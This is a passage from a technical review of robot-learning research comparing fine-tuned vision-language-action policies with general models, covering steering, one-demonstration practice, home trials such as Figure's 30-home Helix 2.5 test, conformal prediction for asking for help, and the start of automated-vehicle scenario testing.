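where η is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step helps both. If they point in opposite directions, the robot gets better at the known task and worse at the others. Nothing in the objective prevents the damage, because the fine-tuning data contain no examples of the other tasks. Narrow data can also teach a model to ignore its instructions, as some VLAs appeared to do on LIBERO.

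Knowledge insulation is a training method meant to limit damage to what a model has already learned. Many VLAs have two parts: a large backbone, already trained on pictures and text, and a smaller "action expert", which turns the backbone's internal signals into smooth movements. The action expert starts with little training, so its early errors are a poor guide for updating the backbone. With knowledge insulation, the action expert still uses the backbone's signals, but its errors don't change the backbone's weights. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting coded movements one symbol at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

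Knowledge insulation protects the backbone from the action expert but not from narrow data, because the backbone still learns from whatever movements the developer chooses. *π0.7*, an April 2026 paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues from the company Physical Intelligence, combines the method with training on web text, videos of people and questions about pictures. Its main experiments don't test knowledge insulation by itself. Other developers freeze most of the weights and train a small add-on, or penalise changes to important weights, as Josifovski and colleagues did with their robot arm.

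### A reasoning model against a fine-tuned VLA

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, published in November 2026, compares specialised robot models with a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to control a robot. Qwen3.8-27B is a general model with 27 billion parameters. The trained model receives camera images, writes out its reasoning about the task and then gives the next position for the robot's hand. Ordinary software moves the arm there, and the model receives new images.

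The model learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations. It made eight attempts at a task from the same starting point, and each attempt earned a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The algorithm then gave each attempt a score:

score = (R − average R of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes the successful choices more likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. The untrained model succeeded about 2% of the time on three of the LIBERO suites, so only about 15% of groups of eight would contain a success. The researchers started with those three suites and later added the fourth, LIBERO-Long.

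The table compares the result with π0.5, which its developers had fine-tuned on demonstrations of every LIBERO task. The last four rows come from LIBERO-PRO.

| Test | Fine-tuned π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects with a new appearance | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
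| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

The specialised model scores 22 to 36 percentage points higher than the general model on the first four tests, where the movements it learned mostly still work, but far lower when the robot has to move differently.

The two models differ in almost every respect, so the apparent trade-off between robustness and adaptability may have other causes. The reasoning model is roughly ten times the size of π0.5, learned by trial and error instead of imitation, and keeps the whole attempt in memory. Any of these differences could explain why it follows new instructions better.

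Comparing one model before and after training is a fairer way to look for erosion. Training on known tasks made the reasoning model better at new ones. Its success rate on LIBERO-Long rose from 0.4% to 39.0% while it trained only on the other three LIBERO suites. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks that it never trained on, its success rate rose from 5.4% to 22.1% after training on LIBERO, and to 37.3% after further training on two tasks from another benchmark, RoboDojo.

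The model also kept its other abilities. Its average score on nine tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and vision was 81.6 before the robot training and 81.5 after it. The researchers chose reinforcement learning partly because earlier work had found that it weakens other skills less than imitation learning does. But they did not fine-tune the same model on demonstrations for comparison, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning was the reason the scores held steady.

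We don't have the equivalent figures for π0.5. Its low score on new tasks would be evidence of erosion only if it had done better on them before fine-tuning, and it may not have. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) tested the general version of π0.5 on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks without demonstrations, and it completed none of them. The unfamiliar simulator may account for much of this, but fine-tuning still can't have eroded an ability that the model didn't have in that setting.

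### Speed, cost and results on a real robot

The reasoning model is much slower than π0.5. It generates about 3,200 tokens, or word fragments, before each move. That takes 4.3 seconds on a GB300, a data-centre chip, and would take about 15 seconds on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A typical attempt in training took about 20 moves, so the model would need nearly five minutes of computation per attempt on the consumer card. π0.5 takes about 0.15 seconds on an older card to plan its next ten small movements.

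The arm stands still while the model reasons, so it could not catch a glass that starts to slip. Cutting the reasoning to about a quarter made the model faster, but its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. The speeds above also depend on a compressed version of the model, which is less accurate than the version used in the tests.

Training took the equivalent of about 50,000 hours on one H100 chip, or nearly six years. The researchers estimate that training with their improved software would take 30,000 hours.

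The model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled before. It picked up objects in 12 of 20 trials and used a set square to align three blocks in 6 of 10. Because there were only 30 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The untrained model failed every time, and a version trained only on LIBERO succeeded 7 times, 6 of them at picking up objects. None of the three models could lift an air pump or a brush.

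These trials show that skills can transfer from simulation to an unfamiliar robot, but the final model had practised both tasks in simulation. The trials didn't include a VLA, so they can't show which kind of model copes better with the real world. The model was also far from a general assistant, succeeding in only 21 of 540 attempts on the full RoboDojo benchmark. Of those successes, 15 came from the two tasks it had trained on. More than two-thirds of the attempts failed because the model ran out of room in its memory.

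The best general-purpose models can control a robot without this training. Through the same interface, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of LIBERO attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 76.2% at their highest reasoning settings. At medium settings, both succeeded about half the time. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra have also beaten the best earlier policies on RoboDojo and RoboLab. On standard LIBERO, though, GPT-6 Astra is 16 points behind π0.5, which is far smaller and faster.

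### Steering a policy towards a different object

A fine-tuned policy that picks up the wrong object may still be able to pick up the right one. In November 2026, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues tested this idea in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* by redirecting policies without changing their weights.

π0.5 starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in ten steps. The researchers' method adds a small push at each step. Beforehand, it learns 64 possible pushes from existing demonstrations, choosing ones that have consistent effects across scenes and differ from each other. The researchers then measure where each push moves the hand. When the robot is working, the software receives the position of the right object and chooses the strengths of the pushes, α, to minimise

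(distance from the hand's predicted position to the target)² + λ × (sum of the squared strengths)

The second term, weighted by the constant λ, discourages strong pushes.

The researchers tried the method on four policies. Each cell of the table gives the success rate without and with steering on LIBERO-PRO.

| Policy | New task | Swapped positions | New appearance | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
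| π0.5 | 26.0% → 52.1% | 26.6% → 45.6% | 86.5% → 73.2% | 96.4% → 84.1% |
| π0 | 21.1% → 34.2% | 5.0% → 20.5% | 79.0% → 64.2% | 88.1% → 71.6% |
| FastWAM | 14.6% → 31.8% | 0.6% → 20.9% | 79.2% → 66.9% | 81.2% → 69.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 23.5% → 39.5% | 3.2% → 24.2% | 83.4% → 69.5% | 95.0% → 79.5% |

Steering helped every policy with new tasks and swapped positions, but hurt every policy when only the appearance or wording changed. Two older steering methods usually showed the same pattern, though they helped less with new tasks and swapped positions. One of them did more harm to π0, whose success on reworded instructions fell from 88.1% to 49.5%. There were a few exceptions to the pattern. For example, the other older method raised π0.5's success on reworded instructions by 1.4 points.

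This trade-off arises because the method also steers policies that are already doing the right thing. If the robot could detect when its usual movement was wrong, it could steer only then. Using the better of the two π0.5 figures for each kind of change gives an average of about 70%, compared with 59% without steering and 64% with it. The car that can measure friction avoids its trade-off in the same way.

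Steering also had an unfair advantage because the simulator supplied the exact position of the correct object. On a separate set of 62 difficult tasks, steering raised π0.5's success rate from 5.0% to 20.3% with exact positions, and to 17.1% when another AI model located the object in the camera image. Most of the improvement therefore remained without exact positions, at least on those tasks.

### Why π0.5 has two different scores on new tasks

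Without steering, π0.5 succeeded in 26.0% of attempts at new tasks when Gökmen and colleagues ran the published model themselves. The comparison with the reasoning model listed a success rate of only 0.75% for π0.5. The reasoning model's developers did not run π0.5 for that comparison, but averaged its results over the four suites in the first version of the LIBERO-PRO paper.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, because about 208 of the 800 attempts behind the higher figure succeeded, while a success rate of 0.75% would give about six. For the other three kinds of change, the two sets of figures differ by less than ten percentage points. The other policies in the steering study also succeeded in 15% to 24% of attempts at new tasks, so the cause is probably a difference in the tasks or in how the researchers ran them, rather than something particular to π0.5. Neither paper identifies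 the cause.

The higher figure is better evidence about the published model, because the researchers measured it directly and under the same conditions as three other policies. Using it reduces the reasoning model's lead on new tasks from 57 points to 31. That lead is still large, but it no longer suggests that a fine-tuned policy almost never follows a new instruction.

### Whether the skills were there all along

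Gökmen and colleagues argue that steering a policy only changes which of its existing movements it chooses. They prove that, in an idealised version of the method, a movement with zero probability before steering still has zero probability afterwards. This restriction is weak, because it allows steering to produce movements too unlikely to count as skills in any practical sense. In 205 recorded cases where π0.5 was failing, for example, the researchers estimated that its typical chance of moving towards the target without steering was about 1 in 10²².

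Steering controls only the position of the hand, so π0.5 still has to grasp and release the object. Random pushes of the same size gave no improvement on the 62 difficult tasks. Moving the hand straight towards the target and then returning control to π0.5 worked fairly well on those tasks, with 16.7% success, but on LIBERO-PRO it did much worse than π0.5 did on its own. The policy therefore seems to contribute useful skill in approaching and handling objects. At least some of its failures on new tasks come from choosing the wrong movement rather than from having lost the ability to make the right one.

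Steering also worked on a real arm with a version of π0.5 trained on real-robot data. When a person or another AI model indicated the target, the average score rose from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counting as half. The rate of full success rose from 28% to 67%. But each figure comes from fewer than 50 trials, and the author who judged the trials knew which method the robot was using.

### Learning a new task from one demonstration

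In August 2026, Kowshik and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to imitate a single demonstration of each task. They then froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a small additional network that corrected its movements.

On LIBERO-Long, average success rose from 0% to 33.5% after the demonstration and to 91.2% after practice. On three household tasks in another simulator, RoboCasa, it rose from 22.2% after the demonstration to 89.3% after practice. The robot never succeeded at a fourth task, loading and closing a dishwasher, which took much longer to perform.

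The researchers then moved the objects on three of the LIBERO-Long tasks to compare the practised policy with one that had imitated 50 demonstrations.

| Objects moved by up to | One demonstration | One demonstration and practice | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

On average, practice recovered much of the benefit of the extra demonstrations at 5 cm but only about half of it at 10 cm. The results differed greatly between tasks. When the robot had to put a bowl in a drawer, the practised policy did better than the policy trained on 50 demonstrations at every distance. On the other two tasks, the practised policy succeeded in about 18% of attempts at 10 cm, compared with 72% for the policy trained on 50 demonstrations.

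Practising a known task raised the robot's average success with reworded instructions, new colours, new object shapes and at every distance in the table. But when two objects swapped places, the policy failed every time, both before and after practice, even though the practised policy succeeded in 88.7% of attempts at the same five tasks in their usual layout. Practice around one demonstration seems to extend a movement to nearby situations, but it doesn't teach the robot to look for an object somewhere else.

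Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice closed most of the remaining gap without more demonstrations. The method resembles the automatic domain randomisation that OpenAI used for its robot hand. It helps because it turns larger movements of the objects into known perturbations.

One demonstration takes a person little effort, but the robot needs much more experience of its own. In simulation, it collected the equivalent of about 200 full-length attempts at each task before the main practice started. On a real robot, about six hours of practice raised the success rate for putting a knife and a toy doughnut on a plate from 27% to 80%, over 15 trials. An owner might accept that much practice for a daily chore, but not for one the robot will do only once.

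The comparison also can't separate the effect of demonstrations from the effect of practice. The policy with 50 demonstrations had no practice, and it might have beaten the other two by more with some. The researchers didn't test whether the adapted policy could still do unrelated tasks.

### π0.7 and the case against a trade-off

π0.7 is the strongest evidence that one model can be both reliable at known tasks and able to attempt new ones. It has about five billion parameters, and Ai and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning it for any particular task.

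The model's training data include good demonstrations, poor ones, failures and recordings of robots controlled by earlier models. A model that imitated all of this would copy the mistakes and poor technique too, so the researchers labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, they ask the model for quality 5, high speed and no mistakes. They can also give it a picture, generated by another AI model, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

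The researchers trained eight models on laundry data, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings or all of them, each with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, but the extra data could make the models without labels worse. Mixing different kinds of data need not reduce performance if the model can tell them apart.

π0.7 roughly matched specialists that Physical Intelligence had trained with reinforcement learning to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. It completed more boxes per hour than the specialist, and more of the harder laundry items. It also came close to fine-tuned specialists on six other tasks, including peeling vegetables, making a peanut butter sandwich and replacing a bin bag.

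The same model could do several short tasks for which the researchers had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press and scooping rice into a cooker. It also folded T-shirts on a large two-armed robot whose training data included no laundry. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators using that robot to fold shirts for the first time. On average, the operators completed 90.9% of the task and the model completed 85.6%.

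π0.7 could carry out a long new task, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, only when a person guided it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used records of this coaching to train a version that generated the instructions itself and did about as well as the coached robot. This is adaptation after some experience rather than zero-shot success, though it needed no new demonstrations of the movements. The model also needed the generated pictures to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training data contained only the opposite direction.

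It is hard to know how new these tasks were. The robot data contained no episodes of loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from outside the company. The variety of the robot data clearly mattered, as π0.7 did much worse at new short tasks when trained without the most varied 20% than when trained without a random 20%.

The results are strong evidence that a robot can be reliable without being specialised. Specialists may still be useful, because π0.7 learned partly from recordings of the specialists it was compared with. When the researchers trained it without any recordings of robots working autonomously, it performed worse on all four tasks they checked. Developers may therefore need to train specialists first and then combine their skills in a generalist. The specialists were also based on the older π0.6, and one based on π0.7 might do better.

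### What the comparisons hold fixed

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison between policies trained on a single task and policies of a similar design that had first trained on many tasks. The researchers ran blind trials in random order, which reduces the risk that a judge favours one policy. Broad training made the policies more successful and robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. This supports using general training as a foundation for a specialist, but it doesn't establish what the specialist loses on other tasks.

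The other comparisons vary in how much they can show about the cause of a difference.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model and fine-tuned π0.5 | The benchmarks | Size, earlier training, training method and speed |
| π0.5 with and without steering | The model's weights and the tasks | Steering supplied the object's position and took 0.52 seconds per plan instead of 0.15 |
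| One demonstration with practice, and 50 demonstrations | The original π0.5 and the test positions | The amount of human data and the amount of practice |
| π0.7 and earlier specialists | The tasks | The underlying model and the training data, which included the specialists' own recordings |

A direct test of erosion would start by measuring one general model's success on a set of new tasks. Researchers would then fine-tune one copy on a single known task, and give another copy the same amount of training on that task mixed with varied data. Testing all three versions on both the known and the new tasks would show how much fine-tuning reduces success on the new tasks and how much of that loss the mixed data prevents. The original model would need to succeed at the new tasks some of the time, because a success rate of 0% cannot fall.

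Even if fine-tuning erodes general ability, a developer can keep the original model as well. A household robot could use a specialist for the laundry and switch to a generalist when it encounters an unfamiliar appliance. It would need enough computing power to run both, and it would have to recognise that the appliance is unfamiliar before the specialist tries to operate it.

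## Trials in unfamiliar homes and the use of human help

A developer can test adaptability directly by taking a household robot to a home that isn't in its training data. These trials are slow and expensive, so they contain far fewer attempts than simulated benchmarks, and the results depend heavily on how the developer runs the trials.

### How a home trial works

Developers first hold out some homes, meaning they collect no training data there. They may also hold out objects. A robot in a new home can still be handling a familiar kind of mug, so a useful report specifies exactly what was new: the building, the individual objects, the kinds of object or the task.

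Someone has to reset the scene before each attempt. Putting every toy back in the same place tests only one arrangement, while scattering the toys at random tests many but may give one policy easier scenes than another. It helps if the person resetting the scene doesn't know which policy will run next.

The definition of success can change the result even more. Suppose a robot has to put 14 toys in a basket and has an independent 94% chance of succeeding with each one. If the developers give partial credit for each toy, it scores 94%. If they count only attempts in which every toy reaches the basket, it scores 0.94¹⁴, or about 42%.

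Small trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate from about 49% to 94%. Testing in more homes reduces this uncertainty more than repeating the test in one home, because a single obstacle, such as an awkward sofa, can make every attempt in the same room fail.

A video of one successful attempt is even weaker evidence. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, showed its Helix 02 model unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. But the company gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the footage took, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

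### π0.5 and the number of training homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested the VLA of the same name in three real homes that were not in its training data. Two-armed robots on wheels put items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each setting and scored them by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The robots did consistently well and scored similarly in mock homes, so the researchers used mock homes for the detailed comparisons.

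Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes out the next step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces the movements for that step. Its training data included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But in the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as robots fixed to tables, laboratory recordings, and pictures and text from the web.

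To test how much the variety of homes mattered, the researchers trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave each version the same number of distinct training samples, so that the versions with more locations did not also have more data. Average performance on four chores in the mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes.

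This result suggests that a robot with broad enough training may lose little by having no data from a particular home, at least for tidying and making beds. Data from the test homes was also not enough by itself, since a model trained on it without the data from other robots and the web did significantly worse than the full model. Both findings matter for a maker who plans to send staff to record demonstrations in every customer's home, though they come from one company's robots and a handful of chores.

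### What familiar tests can miss

The researchers also removed parts of the training data to measure what each contributed. Performance on the four chores fell significantly without the data from other robots, but did not change by a statistically significant amount without the web data. A developer relying only on these results might have dropped the web data to save money.

A second test had a different result. The researchers placed several objects on a kitchen counter and asked the robot to put a particular one in the drawer or the sink. They recorded how often it chose the right object and how often it also put that object in the right place. Some objects were new examples of kinds in the training data, and others were of kinds absent from it. Removing the web data made the model significantly worse with the unfamiliar kinds. Black and colleagues suggest that the web data contain broad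 knowledge about objects that is missing from the robot recordings.

The four chores already took place in unfamiliar rooms, so testing in a new home may not reveal a weakness with new objects. Developers need to vary the type of novelty deliberately. Training in more locations improved performance with both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, but the improvement was faster with familiar ones.

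The finding that web data made no difference to chores is also uncertain. It rests on ten trials per task for each version of the model. In a separate comparison, the robot did significantly worse when the version without web data chose the steps and the full model carried them out than when the full model did both. Web data may therefore help with ordinary chores too, by an amount that the first comparison had too few trials to detect.

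### Figure's trial in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published a much larger trial of its new model, Helix 2.5. According to Figure's chief executive, who also posted four hours of video, the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026). A humanoid robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, describes the procedure. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It bought the toys, towels and bedding separately, used an AI model to check that none of them appeared in the data for the three tasks, and had people review the result. It used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in the homes. Before each attempt, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels without arranging them and messed up the bed.

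Figure gave no partial credit in its main results. The robot had to get all 13 to 15 toys into the basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. It had three minutes for each of four towels, and a folded towel that missed the basket counted as a failure. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure.

The main comparison was between two sets of policies. One started from random weights and trained only on the data for each task. The other first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, and then on the same task data. Figure kept the network design, training settings and test conditions the same for both. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that the evaluation was blind.

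| Task | Without human recordings | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts in its chart work out at 8.3%.

The difference is far too large to be chance, even allowing for repeated attempts in the same homes. With m attempts per home and a correlation of ρ between results in the same home, n attempts carry about as much information as

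n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Figure made 14 attempts per home on average. If ρ were 0.2, the 420 attempts would be worth about 117, and the margin of error on the 56% would grow from about 5 percentage points to 9. The gap between the two sets of policies is 48 points.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The policies without human recordings had no pretraining, which is an unusually weak starting point in 2026. Most VLAs, including Helix 02, start from a model already trained on pictures and text. The experiment shows that pretraining on human recordings is much better than no pretraining. Showing whether it is also better than the usual method would require testing a version of Helix 2.5 that started from a vision-language model.

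### How new the homes and tasks were

In this trial, "zero-shot" means that the homes and objects were new to the robot. Figure had already fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three tasks from a shared base model, using data from other places, so the results do not show whether the robot could attempt a fourth task.

The human recordings may also have covered the three tasks quite well. No single task made up more than 1.90% of Index, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report by the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech (腾讯科技). But Figure says Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's collection would be more than 950 hours, over twice the household data that π0.5 had from wheeled robots. Helix 2.5 may have trained on a smaller collection, but a small percentage of Index can still include many hours of a single task.

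极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry say the model does not generalise at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with 237 complete successes in homes where Figure had collected no data if it refers to new homes, but the trial gives no evidence against it if it refers to new tasks.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the place where it was tested. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task data. This agrees with the π0.5 result that broad training can replace training in the customer's own home, but it is weaker evidence because the two Helix models also differ in their earlier training.

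Figure's claim that more human data brings predictable improvement should be treated with more caution. The company trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by a predictable amount. This error doesn't measure how often the robot succeeds at a task, and a small reduction in it might make a large difference to bed-making or none.

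The robot is fairly reliable with single objects, even though its all-or-nothing scores are much lower. If it had the same, independent chance of success with each toy, a 40% chance of tidying all the toys, about 14 of them, implies a chance of roughly 94% for each one. The equivalent figure for towels is 89%. But to tidy the whole room 90% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with each toy more than 99% of the time, or notice and correct its mistakes. Helix 2.5 can sometimes correct a mistake. In one of Figure's videos, it missed an object and tried again from another angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In the same video, a person handed the robot the basket, and in another the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

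### Which chores are closest to working

Figure chose chores on which robots had already made some of the most progress. In February 2026, seven months before the trial, Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks for Epoch AI on a scale from early research to full commercial use.

| Task | Rating | Evidence from new homes or with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | A Physical Intelligence model folded 50 new items in a new home |
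| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 tidied and made beds in new homes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Some wiping and putting away in new homes |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Essentially untested |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Essentially untested |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Essentially untested |

"Validated in lab" means that robots have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled conditions. Helix 2.5 adds much better evidence about new homes for the first two rows but doesn't change the other four. Its 56% is also well below their 90% threshold for a large consumer market.

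Their report also describes a robot from the company DYNA that is reliable because its work hardly varies. It folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. These robots handle uniform items, while Figure's robot had to walk around a stranger's home and fold whatever towels it was given. The gap between 99% and 89% per towel therefore can't be attributed to the policies alone.

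Rivière and Denain warn that a new room may be an easier test than a familiar object in an unusual state. Developers had not tested whether their robots could handle a nearly full dishwasher, dried food on a plate or a new appliance's controls. A trial of tidying and folding would not test these situations, whether it covered 30 homes or 3,000.

### Shared tests and the safety standard

Each company designs its own home trial, so the results are hard to compare. Shared competitions give every team the same rules, which solves this problem but also lets teams prepare.

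RoboCup@Home, an annual competition for service robots that began in 2006, takes place mostly in a mock apartment. Teams can study the rulebook beforehand and map the apartment during the set-up days, so most of the tests reward robustness. A few reward zero-shot adaptability. In one, the robot receives a randomly generated command, and in another, it serves customers in a restaurant the team has not mapped.

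The European Robotics League used both task benchmarks, which covered a whole job such as answering the door and dealing with the visitor, and functionality benchmarks, which tested one ability such as recognising objects. A robot that recognises objects 95% of the time but can't bring the right cup probably has a problem with planning or grasping. The functionality benchmarks mainly tested robustness, because they repeated one operation under controlled variation. One task benchmark tested adaptation after experience, since the robot had to find out what had changed in the apartment and update its map.

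BEHAVIOR simulates the chores, so it can test much longer ones. The 2025 challenge had 50 household tasks and gave teams 10,000 human demonstrations of them. The winning entry earned about 26% of the available credit, including partial credit. Since the tasks are the same in training and testing, the challenge rewards reliability over long sequences of steps more than the ability to do something new.

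ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, addresses robustness to identified hazards rather than success at chores. Published in 2014, it covers robots that do chores, help people move or carry people. The manufacturer has to identify hazards, such as crushing a hand or making a wrong autonomous decision, and reduce the risk from each.

### Asking for help when unsure

A robot that can't handle a novel situation may still be useful if it recognises the problem and asks a person for help. Deciding when to ask is difficult. A robot that asks about everything makes few mistakes but saves its owner little effort, so a trial should report both how often the robot asked for help and how often it succeeded.

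Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting this threshold. Let f(a | x) be the probability that the robot's model assigns to action a in situation x. The developers collect n calibration situations in which they know the right action, and calculate a score for each:

score = 1 − f(right action | situation)

A high score means the model gave the right action a low probability. The developers choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action for which 1 − f(a | x) is at most q. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person for help.

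The method guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the right action is among those kept. If the new situation comes from the same distribution as the calibration situations, its score is equally likely to fall in any position among all n + 1 scores. The chance that it falls in the first k positions is therefore at least k/(n + 1). With 99 calibration situations and ε = 0.1, k is 90, and the guarantee is 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but if they are poor, the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often.

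KnowNo, a 2023 system from researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several possible next steps, along with the option that none of them is right, and gives each a probability. In one example, a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. With q at 0.7, the robot keeps any action with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks which the person meant. In the experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rate with less human help than the methods the researchers compared it with.

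The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the calibration data, so it doesn't hold for novel ones. Suppose 20% of the situations in a customer's home are unlike anything in the calibration data, and the model confidently picks a single wrong action in each of them. If the guarantee is 90% for familiar situations, the robot keeps the right action among its options in only 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all situations, and it never asks for help in the novel ones. Conformal prediction is therefore better at handling ambiguous requests of a known kind than at recognising an unfamiliar appliance. Developers can help by calibrating in many homes and treating each home as one sample, but the guarantee still covers only homes like those.

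Failure detectors monitor the robot while it works. FAIL-Detect (2025) learns only from successful attempts and raises an alarm when the current attempt looks too different from them. SAFE (2025) learns from both successes and failures, using the internal signals of a VLA, and was tested on tasks left out of its training. Both use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from successful attempts. This limits false alarms during attempts that resemble the calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a given share of failures. In an unfamiliar home, even a successful attempt may differ enough from that data to set off the alarm.

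An alarm is only useful if the robot has a good response. Pausing helped most policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0, though probably for reasons that would not hold in a kitchen. Asking a person works when the robot doesn't know what to do next, as when people talked π0.7 through using an air fryer. Human help is less useful when the difficulty is physical. Black and colleagues had an expert choose each step for π0.5, and the robot did slightly worse than when the model chose the steps. Some of π0.5's remaining problems, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard to open, required better movements rather than better instructions.

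### Remote operators

When instructions aren't enough, a person can control the robot remotely. 1X sells the humanoid NEO, which Rivière and Denain list at $20,000, or $500 a month. When the company opened orders in October 2025, it said owners could schedule a remote operator for chores the robot could not yet do by itself. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal that month, a person controlled NEO through every chore. Rivière and Denain wrote in February 2026 that NEO's plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous either.

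These demonstrations show heavy reliance on operators around the time of the launch, but not what share of chores operators do in customers' homes. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, also said that many unusual cases needed remote control.

A demonstration under remote control can show what the robot's body is able to do, such as open a particular dishwasher, but the operator does the adapting. Figure's rule that any safety intervention counts as a failure avoids crediting the robot with a person's adaptability. For a product that includes remote help, a trial should report success without help, success with help and the operator's time per chore.

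The operator's time also affects whether the product can make money. Suppose a robot works four hours a day and an operator controls it for 10% of that time. At $20 an hour, those 12 hours a month would cost $240, almost half of a $500 monthly fee. At 25%, the operator would cost $600 and the maker would lose money on every customer. Robots can be trained on recordings of the operator's work, so the cost may fall as the same problems come up again in other homes. The owner also has to accept that a stranger can see inside the house. Robotaxi companies use remote staff too, but a stopped car may need help within seconds, while laundry can wait until an operator is free.

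## Tests of automated vehicles against listed and rare scenarios

Showing statistically that an automated vehicle is safe would take billions of kilometres of ordinary driving, as de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*. Developers therefore stage or simulate the situations they want to test instead of waiting for rare events to occur on the road. Some tests vary a familiar situation within set ranges, which measures robustness. Others use situations that were rare or absent in the vehicle's training, which reveals more about adaptability.

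### How a cut-in becomes a set of tests

In a cut-in, another car moves into the automated vehicle's lane a short distance ahead. To turn this into tests, engineers choose parameters, such as the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how quickly the other car moves sideways. They give each parameter a range, often based on recorded traffic. They then choose one value for each parameter to produce a concrete scenario, which they can run in a simulator or on a track.

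Changing the values can make the task trivial or impossible. Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, the other car cuts in at a steady 20 m/s, and the vehicle takes 0.75 seconds to start braking. To avoid a collision, it must brake at

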